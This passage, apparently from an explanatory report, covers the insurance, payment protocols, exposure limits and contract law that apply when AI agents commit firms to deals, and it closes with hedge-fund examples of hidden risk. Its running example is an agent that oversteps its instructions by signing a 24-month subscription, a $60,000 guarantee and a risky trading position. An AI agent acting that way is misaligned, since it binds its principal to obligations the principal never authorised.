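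4. The system releases the user's money. If an AI assistant is acting for the user, the assistant must approve the release, together with either the user or the underwriter.
5. An evaluator checks the outcome, and the escrow account pays the provider or refunds the user. After a covered failure, the provider can lose its collateral, and the underwriter pays the user's loss up to the policy limit.

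In Hua and colleagues' example, a user wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The premium is 20 cents and the collateral is $1. If the agent lost all $10 and the policy covered it in full, the underwriter would have to pay $9 beyond the collateral. The premium therefore covers the expected loss only if such failures happen less than about 2.2% of the time.

The user bears any loss that exceeds the policy limit or that the policy doesn't cover. Suppose the firm in the worked example had insured the $20,000 it put behind the trading position, with a limit of $20,000. In the bad outcome it loses $48,000, so it would still bear $28,000 even if the policy covered a fall in the market.

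Hua and colleagues tested the underwriting rules in a simulation of 5,000 tasks. The median task put about $55 of the user's money at risk, and the average chance of failure was 15%. Simulated users estimated this chance from 100 past transactions and bought cover if their expected loss exceeded the premium. Providers posted collateral 90% of the time when the amount was negligible, but only 10% when it equaled the user's money. If a provider refused, the user went ahead uninsured half the time.

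| Underwriter | Users choosing cover | Reduction in users' losses | Underwriter's final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, no markup on expected cost | 44.6% | 61% | −$1,412 |
| Accurate estimates, 100% markup | 12.6% | 24% | Positive |
| Misses every risk, no markup | 82.0% | Up to 91% | −$67,483 |

A 10% markup turned the accurate underwriter's loss into a balance of $3,419. The 91% reduction is less impressive than it looks. Under the simulation's formula, an underwriter that misses every risk charges no premiums, and it keeps paying claims after its money runs out, which a real one couldn't do. The loss figures also leave out the premiums users paid.

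In the simulation, tasks fail independently and no user can lose more than the money released. The simulation therefore includes no case like the guarantee, which didn't require the firm to release any money but could cost it $60,000.

### From an agent's record to a premium

An underwriter needs some way to tell a risky task from a safe one. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose using the agent's trace, the record of its actions. They argue that insurers shouldn't charge one price for a given model, because the same action might be harmless in a test system and very expensive in a bank.

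Their method first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting, sending a message or moving money. It then scores the action on five points, including whether anyone can reverse it and how much it could affect. An action that is fully reversible scores zero, whatever its other scores. The method combines the average score with the worst scores to get a risk score for the whole trace, and converts that into a probability of a claim. The insurer's expected cost is:

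L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim and S is the size of the loss. D is the deductible, which the customer pays first. C is the policy limit, and ρ is the share of the remaining loss that the customer bears. The factor v reduces the figure if it is unclear whether the agent caused the loss.

Suppose v is 1 and an insurer covers the guarantee with a $5,000 deductible, a $40,000 limit and a customer share of 10%. If the lender called on the guarantee, the insurer would pay $36,000 and the firm $24,000. With a 2% chance of default, the insurer's expected cost would be $720.

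Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated episodes and 1,000 real traces from coding agents. In the simulation, a single price for the product was off by an average of $17,700 per episode, compared with $569 for prices based on traces. Under the single price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, in effect subsidizing financial firms.

Better pricing did not reduce the losses themselves, which required stopping risky actions before they took effect. On the coding traces, Xu and colleagues triggered a review or other control only when the expected saving exceeded its cost. This cut the 95% expected shortfall by 72%, to about $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers gave the same protection but reviewed 51.3% of the episodes, compared with 18.8% under the cost-based rule.

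The results are promising, but the dollar amounts are uncertain. Insurers have no body of settled claims for AI agents, so Xu and colleagues calculated losses with their own rules and used 31 public cases to set the scale. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the rules but can't confirm the size of the losses. Only 41 of the real traces had a financial customer profile. After calibration on the other profiles, the method priced these with an average error of $1,890.

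The method also works only for an agent with a fixed type of task and limited permissions. An agent that can take out subscriptions, give guarantees and trade may be too general to insure this way. If it agrees to a guarantee in an email, the software that sorts its actions could record only that it sent a message.

### What insurance covers now

Many firms may already have some insurance for their agents without knowing it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", where a policy never mentions AI but its general terms cover the loss. This coverage is mainly in cyber, professional and general liability policies. Insurers haven't charged for it, and many don't know how much of it they have. Trout and two coauthors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting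 Company, which has a commercial interest in this market.

Silent coverage is not very reliable for the policyholder either, because the two sides never agreed whether the policy covers losses caused by an agent. Insurers are starting to exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, filed wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions. State regulators have approved over 80% of such forms so far. The standard definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that can create content, which includes both chatbots that draft letters and agents that sign them.

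A firm can instead buy a policy that explicitly covers AI. Trout and colleagues found coverage limits of up to $50 million but described the policies as expensive and often narrow. They typically cover failures such as invented facts, data leaks and copyright infringement. A valid 24-month contract for a service that the firm needs for only three months does not clearly fall into any of these categories.

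### What the user signs

Payment companies have concentrated instead on proving that the user authorized a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses cryptographically signed digital documents called mandates. The merchant receives a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent is buying, and the companies that process the payment receive a payment mandate.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to use mandates. A user who is present sees and approves the final purchase. A user who will be absent signs "open" mandates in advance, which set conditions for the purchase. When the agent later finds something that meets those conditions, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies must check the purchase against the user's conditions using deterministic code rather than a language model. They then return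 signed receipts.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000. The user has to approve the conditions but not the purchase, although a merchant can require confirmation if it isn't sure it can meet the request. The documentation's examples of payment conditions are a budget and a list of allowed payment methods.

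The mandates are useful evidence in a dispute, but AP2 doesn't decide who bears the loss, as Luitel (2026) points out in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*. Whether the law lets the user refuse an unauthorized payment is a separate question.

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) also records the terms of the deal. A group that includes the American Arbitration Association unveiled it on June 24, 2026, according to Four Pillars. The association says in *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* that agents can already commit funds and accept terms, but the law needs a reliable record of what they agreed to.

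Under the Legal Context Protocol (LCP), a merchant publishes a file that tells agents where to find its terms. The file can include a hash, a short code calculated from the terms that changes if anyone edits them. The agent can keep the hash in the transaction record as proof of which version applied. The draft page *Level 1* describes the protocol's lowest level, where an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead has accepted them without a signature. At higher levels the customer's side must sign first, and an early draft of the protocol put software subscriptions at those levels.

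PYMNTS reports that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. That would be a safeguard if a $500 subscription with a two-year term counts as high-value. Without a person's approval, the agent's signature mainly helps the merchant, because it is good evidence that the firm agreed to all 24 months.

### A payment limit is not an exposure limit

Suppose the firm had told its agent to spend no more than $500 a month. The limit would allow the subscription, which costs $500 a month, although it commits the firm to paying $12,000. It would also allow the guarantee, because the firm pays nothing and receives $2,000 when the agent signs it. The limit would block the trading position because of its $20,000 stake. If the firm raised the limit to allow that stake, the agent could take a position that could lose far more than $20,000.

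| Deal | Payment at the start | Maximum exposure at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $500 | $12,000 |
| Guarantee | None; the firm receives $2,000 | $60,000 |
| Trading position | $20,000 | $100,000, if the firm bought the asset and its price fell to zero |
| Total | $20,500 | $172,000 |

A payment limit controls how fast money leaves the account, but not how much the firm has promised to pay. An agent can commit the firm today to a payment due in two years, when refusing to pay would be a breach of contract. Spending alerts have the same weakness, and they sometimes arrive too late.

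An exposure limit applies when the agent signs. It counts the most that the firm could still owe or lose on every live deal, and refuses a new deal that would take the total above the limit:

Exposure on live deals + maximum exposure on the new deal ≤ limit

A subscription would count toward the limit as the monthly payment times the number of months in the minimum term. If the firm could leave at any time for a $3,000 fee, it could instead count that fee plus any payments due during the notice period. A free trial that becomes a $6,000 contract would count as $6,000 from the first day, unless the firm had already arranged to cancel it. A guarantee would count at its full amount. A trading position would count as the stake plus any liability beyond it. A bet on a falling price may have no maximum loss, so the agent would have to ask a person first, as it would for an uncapped indemnity.

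With a limit of $25,000, the agent could sign the subscription and would have $13,000 left. It couldn't give the guarantee or take the trading position, but it could put the $13,000 into a position that can't lose more than its stake. Each monthly payment on the subscription would free up $500. The firm would still need a payment limit, since an agent could otherwise pay out its $25,000, sign new contracts and pay out another $25,000.

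All of the firm's agents have to share one running total. If two agents each see $13,000 available and each sign a $13,000 contract, the firm's exposure rises to $38,000. The system should therefore reserve the amount before an agent signs. AP2 has a similar rule for single purchases. An agent that has used an open mandate for one checkout can't try another until it receives a rejection.

Existing protocols could help apply such limits. AP2 lets developers define new conditions if they specify the data each one needs and how to evaluate it, so they could add a maximum term or a maximum total commitment. LCP's machine-readable terms could supply the figures. But a guarantee to a supplier's lender may never go through a merchant's checkout, so the signing tool that files documents in the firm's register would have to check these limits too.

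### Good contracts above the limit

Long contracts are often cheaper. If the firm needed the service for two years, the contract would cost $12,000, while a $700 monthly plan would cost $16,800. An agent with an exposure limit of $5,000 would have to choose the monthly plan, which wastes $4,800. A guarantee with a 2% chance of default also counts the same toward the limit as one with a 20% chance.

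The firm can avoid most of this cost by requiring approval above the limit instead of banning the deal. A person who sees "24 months, $12,000 in total" can decide quickly whether the firm needs the service for that long. This works less well if the agent asks 50 times a day, because people stop reading the requests. Xu and colleagues' selective reviews would reduce the number of requests, but they depend on an estimate of the expected loss. For guarantees and uncapped indemnities, which an ordinary firm seldom needs, it seems better for the agent to ask every time.

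### Insurance still needs an estimate

An insurer has to estimate how often agents fail and how much each failure costs, which is the work the firm hoped to avoid. Hua and colleagues say that risk modeling is the bottleneck for their standard. Good providers have to post unnecessary collateral if the underwriter's estimates are too high, and the underwriter runs out of money if the estimates are too low.

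Past claims may not help much either. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so records of past losses soon describe agents that are no longer in use. They would supplement these records with tests of how often the current system fails in realistic conditions, and with red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it fail badly. Such tests might show that an agent gives guarantees too readily, but not whether a particular supplier will default.

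Insurance shifts the job of estimating the risk to someone who can spread it and who loses money if the estimate is wrong. The insurer's quote also helps the firm judge a deal before signing it. If the insurer wants $6,000 to take over a guarantee for which the agent collected $2,000, the agent may have charged too little. The quote is less reliable if the insurer can't tell low-risk customers from high-risk ones. In Xu and colleagues' model, where everyone pays the same price, low-risk customers leave and the price rises for those who remain.

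A firm with full cover might also supervise its agent less carefully, as lenders with government guarantees did with their borrowers. Deductibles and collateral reduce this problem by leaving part of the loss with the people who could have prevented it.

### When many agents fail together

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each of which has promised to pay a customer $60,000 if its agent leaks data. Each firm has a 2% chance of a leak. If the leaks are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 claims, or $1.2 million, and will almost never have more than 40. With premiums of $1.8 million, it should usually make a profit.

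Suppose that half of each firm's 2% comes from a flaw in a model they all use. There is then a 1% chance that the flaw causes a leak at every firm at once, and the insurer might have to pay $60 million, which is more than 33 years of premiums. Signing up more firms doesn't reduce this risk. Xu and colleagues' formula for such common shocks puts the standard deviation of the average claim at about $5,900 per firm however many firms the insurer covers, while the expected claim is only $1,200.

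This worry is realistic, since Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments. Insurers can charge extra for extreme losses. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, a heavy charge meant that premiums covered a period's claims and expenses 79.8% of the time, up from 4.5%, but fewer customers bought the cover at that price.

Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude failures of the underlying model. This protects the insurer but leaves each firm to pay for the failures it can least control. It could also lead to long disputes, because without good logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the firm's setup caused the loss. For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cover losses in the low tens of billions of dollars and governments to cover most of the rest.

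A firm can't assume that its insurer will be able to pay after a failure that also hits thousands of the insurer's other customers. For obligations that such a failure could trigger, the firm would be safer subtracting only collateral that a third party already holds when it calculates how much of the exposure limit an agent has used. A $60,000 indemnity with $10,000 of such collateral would then count as $50,000, even if insurance covered the full amount.

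## Whether the principal must honour what the agent agreed

The worked example assumed that the agent's promises bind the firm, so all three deals went on the firm's list of obligations. If the firm could disown the guarantee, it would have no $60,000 exposure to price, record or insure. The firm has reason to object, since it told the agent to obtain a service for three months, not 24, and may have told it nothing about guarantees.

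### Contracts that no person reviewed

In the United States, a contract can be valid even if a program agreed to it and no person reviewed it. The main state law is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted this model statute. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated tool that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person's review. The definition covers an inventory system that reorders paper and, on its face, an LLM that signs contracts.

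Under section 14, as enacted in West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also make one with a person. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Automated transaction* includes a third rule, that the ordinary law governing the contract determines its terms. So it doesn't help the firm that nobody there read the 24-month clause.

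Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. The official comments treat the acts of a person's electronic agent, which they describe as a tool, as the person's own. Many places require a guarantee to be in writing, but this may not protect the firm from a guarantee its agent gave electronically, because UETA gives legal recognition to electronic records and signatures.

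Even when a record is attributed to the principal, UETA leaves its effect to the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law, so the principal can still raise ordinary defenses. The drafters illustrated automated ordering with an easy case, in which a computer orders goods when inventory data fall within set parameters. They recognized in 1999 that programs might one day learn from experience and write their own instructions, and thought courts could interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to take account of that. They left open what this would mean for a program that didn't follow its user's wishes.

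### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Courts decide whether a human agent's agreement binds the principal by asking whether the agent had actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on the principal's words and conduct. Apparent authority covers what the other party reasonably believes the agent may do, if that belief comes from something the principal said or did. For example, a firm might tell its purchasing manager never to spend more than $5,000. She could still bind the firm to a $12,000 contract if it gave her that job title and the supplier didn't know about the limit.

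In the worked example, the agent had no actual authority to sign a 24-month contract. But the vendor has a good argument for apparent authority if the firm gave the agent a company account and card, because businesses routinely sign such contracts. The lender's argument is weaker because few firms would let purchasing software guarantee another company's debts. A careful lender would therefore have asked who approved the guarantee.

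A court might not apply these rules to software. If the agent is only a tool, it has no authority to exceed. The firm made the contract itself, using a faulty tool, and its private instructions make no difference to the lender. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood consider another possibility, that the company providing the software acts as the customer's legal agent. The customer is then bound by what the software does within the scope of that company's authority.

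A principal can also approve an unauthorized deal afterward, which lawyers call ratification, and keeping the benefits can count as approval. If the firm keeps the $2,000 fee after finding the guarantee, it will have trouble disowning the guarantee. It also can't safely wait to see how the trading position turns out and object only if the position loses money, because that would give the firm a free put option at the broker's expense. The firm therefore has its best chance of escaping a deal soon after the agent makes it, but acting that quickly is hard without a register.

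### Errors and mistakes

UETA's error-correction rule, section 10, gives a party two ways to avoid an erroneous order. One applies if the parties agreed on a security procedure. Suppose the firm and the vendor agreed to confirm any order with a term longer than 12 months with a code, and the firm followed the procedure but the vendor skipped it. The firm can avoid the order if the vendor would have caught the error by following the procedure too. The official comments apply this to machine errors as well as human ones. The vendor could still argue that the agent chose the longer term on purpose and so made no error.

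The other protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. A seller can't remove this right by contract.

Stern and Greenwood read this second rule as letting customers reverse purchases that a shopping agent got wrong. The official comments to UETA limit the rule to human error and leave errors by an electronic agent to the security-procedure rule or the general law of mistake. That reading seems to fit the statute better, since the text requires an error "made by the individual". The firm couldn't use the rule on either reading, because it isn't an individual.

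That leaves the law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood set out the test in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law. A party can escape a contract because of its own mistake if:

- the mistake was about a basic assumption on which it made the contract;
- the mistake had a material effect that harmed it;
- the risk of such a mistake doesn't fall on it; and
- the other side was aware of the mistake or had good reason to be, or it would be unconscionable to enforce the contract.

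In their example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who has a conference in Paris, Texas. They leave open whether people who use such agents bear the risk of such errors. They also ask whether the hotel should have noticed the mistake if the agent left a note mentioning the conference in Texas. Similarly, if the firm's agent had written to the vendor that it needed the service for only three months, the vendor would have had reason to suspect that a 24-month order was a mistake. Without such a message, the firm would probably lose, because nothing about the order looked strange.

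### A model law for unexpected actions

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025), deals with surprises more directly. The commission adopted the text in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all states that December, but it has no force until a country enacts it. The model law covers systems that don't always give the same output for the same input, so it would apply to an LLM agent.

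Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action it was. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A court can't reject this attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. But under article 8, the other party can't rely on the action if two things are both true:

1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
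2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that the user didn't expect it.

The guarantee might pass this test if lenders rarely see purchasing agents guarantee debts. The subscription probably wouldn't, because the vendor had no reason to think the firm wanted a shorter term.

The first condition could become harder to meet as agents become better known. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have made harm from such behaviour foreseeable, so a deployer can't avoid liability by calling its agent unpredictable. The argument is about liability for harm, but a court could apply the same reasoning to contracts. Publicity would also make it easier to show that the other party should have been suspicious, but that wouldn't be enough for the user, who must meet both conditions. Article 8 applies only if the parties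 haven't agreed otherwise, so a vendor could exclude it in its standard terms.

The European Union leaves most questions of contract formation to national law. Its 2000 directive on electronic commerce requires online sellers to give customers a way to find and correct input errors before they order, although businesses can agree to drop this requirement. UK regulations from 2002 go further and let the customer undo the contract if the seller provided no way to do so, unless a court orders otherwise. Both rules suit a person who might mistype an entry better than an agent that chooses the wrong term and enters it accurately.

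In 2025, the European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules on digital assistants in consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could put in their own contracts. Neither text is legislation, and the institute's governing bodies have not approved the 2026 draft.

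### Payment rules

Whether a bank must refund a payment is a separate question from whether the contract binds the firm. The US rules, as Mondaq explains them, depend on how the money moved:

| Rule | Payments covered | When the payment stands | Main way to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Electronic transfers from consumer accounts | The consumer gave the agent the login or account details, even if the agent then exceeded its instructions | Tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission |
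| Regulation Z | Consumer credit cards | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | Dispute goods or services that the consumer didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed |
| Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | Commercial payment orders and all wire transfers | The bank followed, in good faith, a commercially reasonable security procedure agreed with the customer | Show that the bank didn't follow the procedure |

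Regulation Z gives consumers the most room to object, and in practice the merchant bears the loss if they succeed. The firm in the example is a business, so a transfer from its bank account would fall under Article 4A. If the bank followed the agreed procedure, the payment generally binds the firm even if nobody authorized it.

A refund may not remove much of the firm's exposure. If the firm got back its first $500, the vendor could still claim the other 23 payments. The guarantee involved no outgoing payment, so none of these rules applies to it until the lender demands money.

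Mondaq considers the division of risk fairly clear between banks and their customers, but less clear between users and the companies that provide their agents. No statute governs that second relationship when an agent exceeds its authority, so the result depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it, and what records exist. For example, an agent might book a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition, and the provider could reply that the agent followed the instructions.

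Some card companies may protect cardholders more than the law requires. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only one that protects them against incorrect purchases by AI, but its article relies heavily on one technology company's chief executive.

### Renewals and cancellation

The law gives subscribers additional protections, but mostly if they are consumers. In the United States, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 applies to online sales in which the seller treats silence as agreement to keep paying. The seller must clearly disclose the material terms before it takes the customer's billing details, obtain express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a broader "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step.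 The decision left the 2010 act as the main federal law on online renewals. Many states have their own rules. California's law covers only purchases for personal, family or household use.

An agent makes the consent requirement harder to apply. The act doesn't say whether a user has given informed consent if the agent read a clear notice that a free trial would become a 12-month contract but never told the user. A seller could point to UETA, which doesn't require anyone to review what an electronic agent agrees to. A regulator could reply that consent isn't informed if no person had the information.

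Consumers in the EU and the UK generally have 14 days to withdraw from a contract made online, with some exceptions. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also provides for renewal reminders and cooling-off periods for consumer subscriptions, but ministers decide when those provisions take effect. Firms do not ordinarily get any of these rights.

Even for consumers, a simple way to cancel mainly helps with plans that renew. It generally doesn't release them from a minimum term that the seller disclosed and they accepted.

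### Terms that move the loss

Sellers can write their own terms without waiting for courts to settle these questions. In *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, Thubron describes terms that the US retailer Target updated on March 22, 2026. If a customer authorizes a Gemini-powered agent to act for them, its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you". The customer is responsible for reviewing what the agent does, and Target doesn't guarantee that the agent will act as the customer intends.

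Target's ordinary return policy still applies, according to a spokesperson, so the terms may cost a customer little if the agent buys the wrong toaster. The same clause in a long subscription would expose the customer to a much larger loss, since there would be nothing to return. It would also weaken any argument that the agent lacked authority, because the customer would have agreed in advance to treat the agent's purchases as their own. But it couldn't remove an individual's right under UETA to undo certain errors they made themselves.

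Providers of agents also limit their liability, but those limits are less certain to hold. Hill (2026) reports that a senior New York enforcement attorney warned in November that terms of service might not fully protect an agent's makers if the agent mishandles users' money, and suggested that consumers might sue under product liability law. Anthropic has told investors that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate", according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. A principal might therefore recover some of its loss from the provider, but it would be unwise to subtract that money from its exposure before anyone has agreed to pay.

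### How settled is the law?

The text of UETA supports lawyers who think existing law is adequate. Its prefatory note states that the actions of machines "programmed and used by people will bind the user of the machine". Proskauer calls the legal basis for electronic transactions well established, even though AI agents are new. Courts also seem reluctant to let a company blame its software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision cited in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. However, that case concerned what a chatbot told a customer, not a contract that an agent signed against its instructions.

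There is also a practical argument for binding the firm that deployed the agent. The firm chose the agent, gave it access and could have limited what it signed, while the vendor saw only an ordinary order. If firms could disown any contract their agents shouldn't have made, vendors would have to check every agent's instructions before selling to it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* takes the opposite view and describes a "legal attribution gap", because technical protocols don't establish an agent's legal authority. The paper treats the legal position of an agent that exceeds its authority or acts unforeseeably as an open question. It also proposes a technical system to fill the gap, so its authors have some reason to emphasize the gap's size.

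Anthropic's registration statement supports this second view, calling it unclear when an agent's actions bind its user. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company noted that it is unsettled how legal doctrines based on human decisions apply when an automated system creates binding obligations. The statement is notable because Anthropic sells agents, but it is only modest evidence about the law. An expert on share offerings says in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. A company also has little to lose by warning investors about a doubtful point.

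The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Under UETA, an ordinary purchase within an agent's instructions very likely binds the principal. Deals outside those instructions are less certain to do so, and the doubt is greater for an unusual deal like the guarantee than for a common one like the subscription. Another article on Mondaq calls such deals "misauthorized", meaning that the user delegated something and the agent and account were genuine, but the result was not what the user meant to allow. Its examples include subscriptions and automatic renewals. The user, merchant, platform and payment company may each have only part of the record, so the outcome may depend on who can prove what happened, and signed mandates would make that easier to prove.

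An appeals court could settle much of this for one state by ruling on an LLM agent that broke a clear instruction while dealing with an innocent counterparty. It would have to decide whether the agent was a tool or something closer to an employee, and whether a counterparty that knows it is dealing with an AI has a duty to ask about the AI's authority. Legislatures could answer the same questions by amending UETA or enacting articles 7 and 8 of the UNCITRAL model law. Disputes between users and providers would need a separate rule. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, is unlikely to help because it concerns safeguards in developing and testing models, not whether agents' contracts bind their users.

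### What a disputed contract costs

Until then, a contract that the firm disputes is itself a contingent obligation. Its expected cost is:

Expected cost of disputing = p × C + D

Here p is the chance that a court will hold the firm to the contract, C is the cost if it does, and D is the cost of the dispute.

For the subscription, C is the $10,500 due for unwanted months. If a dispute would cost $3,000 and the firm has an 80% chance of losing, disputing the contract costs $11,400 on average, so the firm would do better to pay. If the chance of losing is 60%, disputing costs $9,300 on average. The dispute is worthwhile only if the chance of losing is below about 71%. A weak legal defense therefore doesn't reduce the firm's liability, and even one with a 40% chance of success reduces it by only $1,200 on average.

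The two sides may also settle. If the vendor would also spend $3,000 on the dispute, and both sides put the chance at 60%, the vendor can expect to keep $3,300 after its costs. Any settlement between $3,300 and $9,300 would then leave both better off than going to court.

The guarantee is different because the dispute would arise only if the supplier defaulted. Suppose the firm would then spend $15,000 contesting the guarantee and have a 50% chance of success.

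| Measure | Firm accepts the guarantee | Firm contests it after a default |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $1,200 | $900 |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | $24,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum exposure | $60,000 | $75,000 |

The legal defense lowers both averages but raises the most the firm could lose, because the firm might pay for the case and still have to pay the lender. The register should therefore show the full amount and note that the firm disputes it. An exposure limit should also count the full amount until a court or a settlement releases the firm.

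The outcomes of disputed contracts can also be correlated. Suppose the firm's agents have signed 20 unwanted subscriptions like this one, and each has a 50% chance of binding the firm. The expected loss is $105,000, excluding legal costs. If each case depends on its own facts, the total will probably be between about $60,000 and $150,000. But if they all depend on whether an agent's signature binds a firm that told it not to sign, a single ruling could decide them all, and the firm would owe either nothing or $210,000.

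## Whether a good record can reveal hidden risk

A principal with hundreds of contracts to check, some of them in dispute, may prefer to judge the agent by its results, but an agent can make money in almost every month for eight years while taking terrible risks. Lo (2001) built an example of this in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*.

### Capital Decimation Partners

The example is a hypothetical hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners. Lo applied one trading rule to real market prices from January 1992 to December 1999 and compared the results with the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The Sharpe ratio in the last row is the average return above the riskless rate, divided by volatility. Investors often use it to judge whether a return was worth the risk.

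| Measure | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Final value of $100 | $2,721 | $367 |
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The fund made money in every calendar year. It lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, when Russia's default upset markets everywhere, but it gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November and ended the year up 87.3%. An investor could easily have concluded that the fund had shown it could withstand a crisis.

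The fund did nothing but sell put options on the S&P 500. The options lasted up to three months and paid out only if the index ended more than about 7% below its level on the day of the sale. In most months it didn't, so the fund kept what the buyers had paid without needing any skill at picking investments.

The risk lay in the size of the promises. James Hamilton explains on the blog Econbrowser that the fund used its capital as margin for the options and put the proceeds into still larger bets, so a big enough fall in the market would eventually wipe it out. In Lo's record of the first trade, the fund had $10 million of capital and the index stood at 387. The fund sold 2,300 contracts that would together cost it $230,000 for every point the index ended below 360. A fall of about 19% would have used up both the capital and the premiums, and margin calls could have closed the fund sooner.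 The S&P 500 fell by about 20% on a single day in October 1987, but nothing similar happened between 1992 and 1999.

Real funds can have much the same risk. Jurek and Stafford found that their returns as a group resemble those from selling index puts. Their investors therefore had a similar exposure, though this doesn't show that the managers sold puts or were hiding anything.

### How to imitate a skilled manager

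Lo's fund needed a lucky period, and Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, worked out how much luck an imitator needs. They define an unskilled manager as one who has no strategy that beats the benchmark on average. Suppose such a manager wants to match someone who beats safe bonds by 10% every year. Leaving interest aside, the imitator can do this without knowing anything about the other manager's methods:

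1. The imitator starts with $100 of clients' money.
2. The imitator sells options that will pay out $110 in total if a stock index is below a certain level on a certain day. The imitator picks the level so that buyers will pay $10 for the options.
3. The fund now holds $110, which is enough to pay the buyers in full.
4. If the index stays above the level, the fund has gained 10%. If not, the fund pays out all $110 and closes.

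At a fair price, the chance of a payout is 1 in 11, so the fund survives the year with probability 10/11, or 1/1.1, and its expected value is still $100. Foster and Young show that the true chance of collapse is no higher than 1 in 11, because stocks earn more than safe bonds on average, so the price of a put overstates the chance of a payout.

The imitator can repeat the bet every year. After five years, 62% of imitators (1/1.1⁵) have a perfect record. The next table adds an assumption that isn't in the paper, that one manager in ten is skilled and the other nine are imitators.

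| Years | Imitators with a perfect record | Skilled managers, as a share of all perfect records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 11% |
| 5 | 62% | 15% |
| 10 | 39% | 22% |
| 20 | 15% | 43% |
| 50 | 0.9% | 93% |

A good record is therefore evidence of skill, but during the first ten years or so it is very weak evidence. An imitator who claims smaller gains is even harder to detect. One who claims to beat the benchmark by 2% a year has a 37% chance of lasting 50 years.

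### Why pay schemes don't solve the problem

If results can't identify the unskilled managers, investors might hope to design a contract that only skilled managers would accept. Let xₜ be the factor by which a fund beats its benchmark in year t, so that 1.1 means 10%. Foster and Young's theorem has two parts:

- An unskilled manager can produce any sequence of results x₁, …, x_T, each at least 1, with probability at least 1/(x₁ × … × x_T).
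- Under any contract that never requires the manager to pay, the imitator's expected fee, as a share of the expected return on the fund, is at least as high as that of the skilled manager.

The theorem assumes that investors see returns but not positions, and that the imitator can sell fairly priced options at no cost. It doesn't assume that managers are dishonest. An imitator may sincerely believe in a strategy that has only been lucky, and the investors lose their money either way. A cautious manager might not want to risk the collapse, but Foster and Young point out that running several funds with independent bets could spread the manager's risk.

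In one of their examples, a fund starts with $100 million and charges 2% of its assets plus 20% of gains above the benchmark. Over ten years, the imitator can expect to earn more than $40 million in fees. The skilled manager, whose fund grows much faster on average, can expect more than $80 million.

Several popular reforms fail to change this:

- **High-water marks.** The manager earns a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak. The imitator's fund grows every year until it collapses, so it always qualifies.
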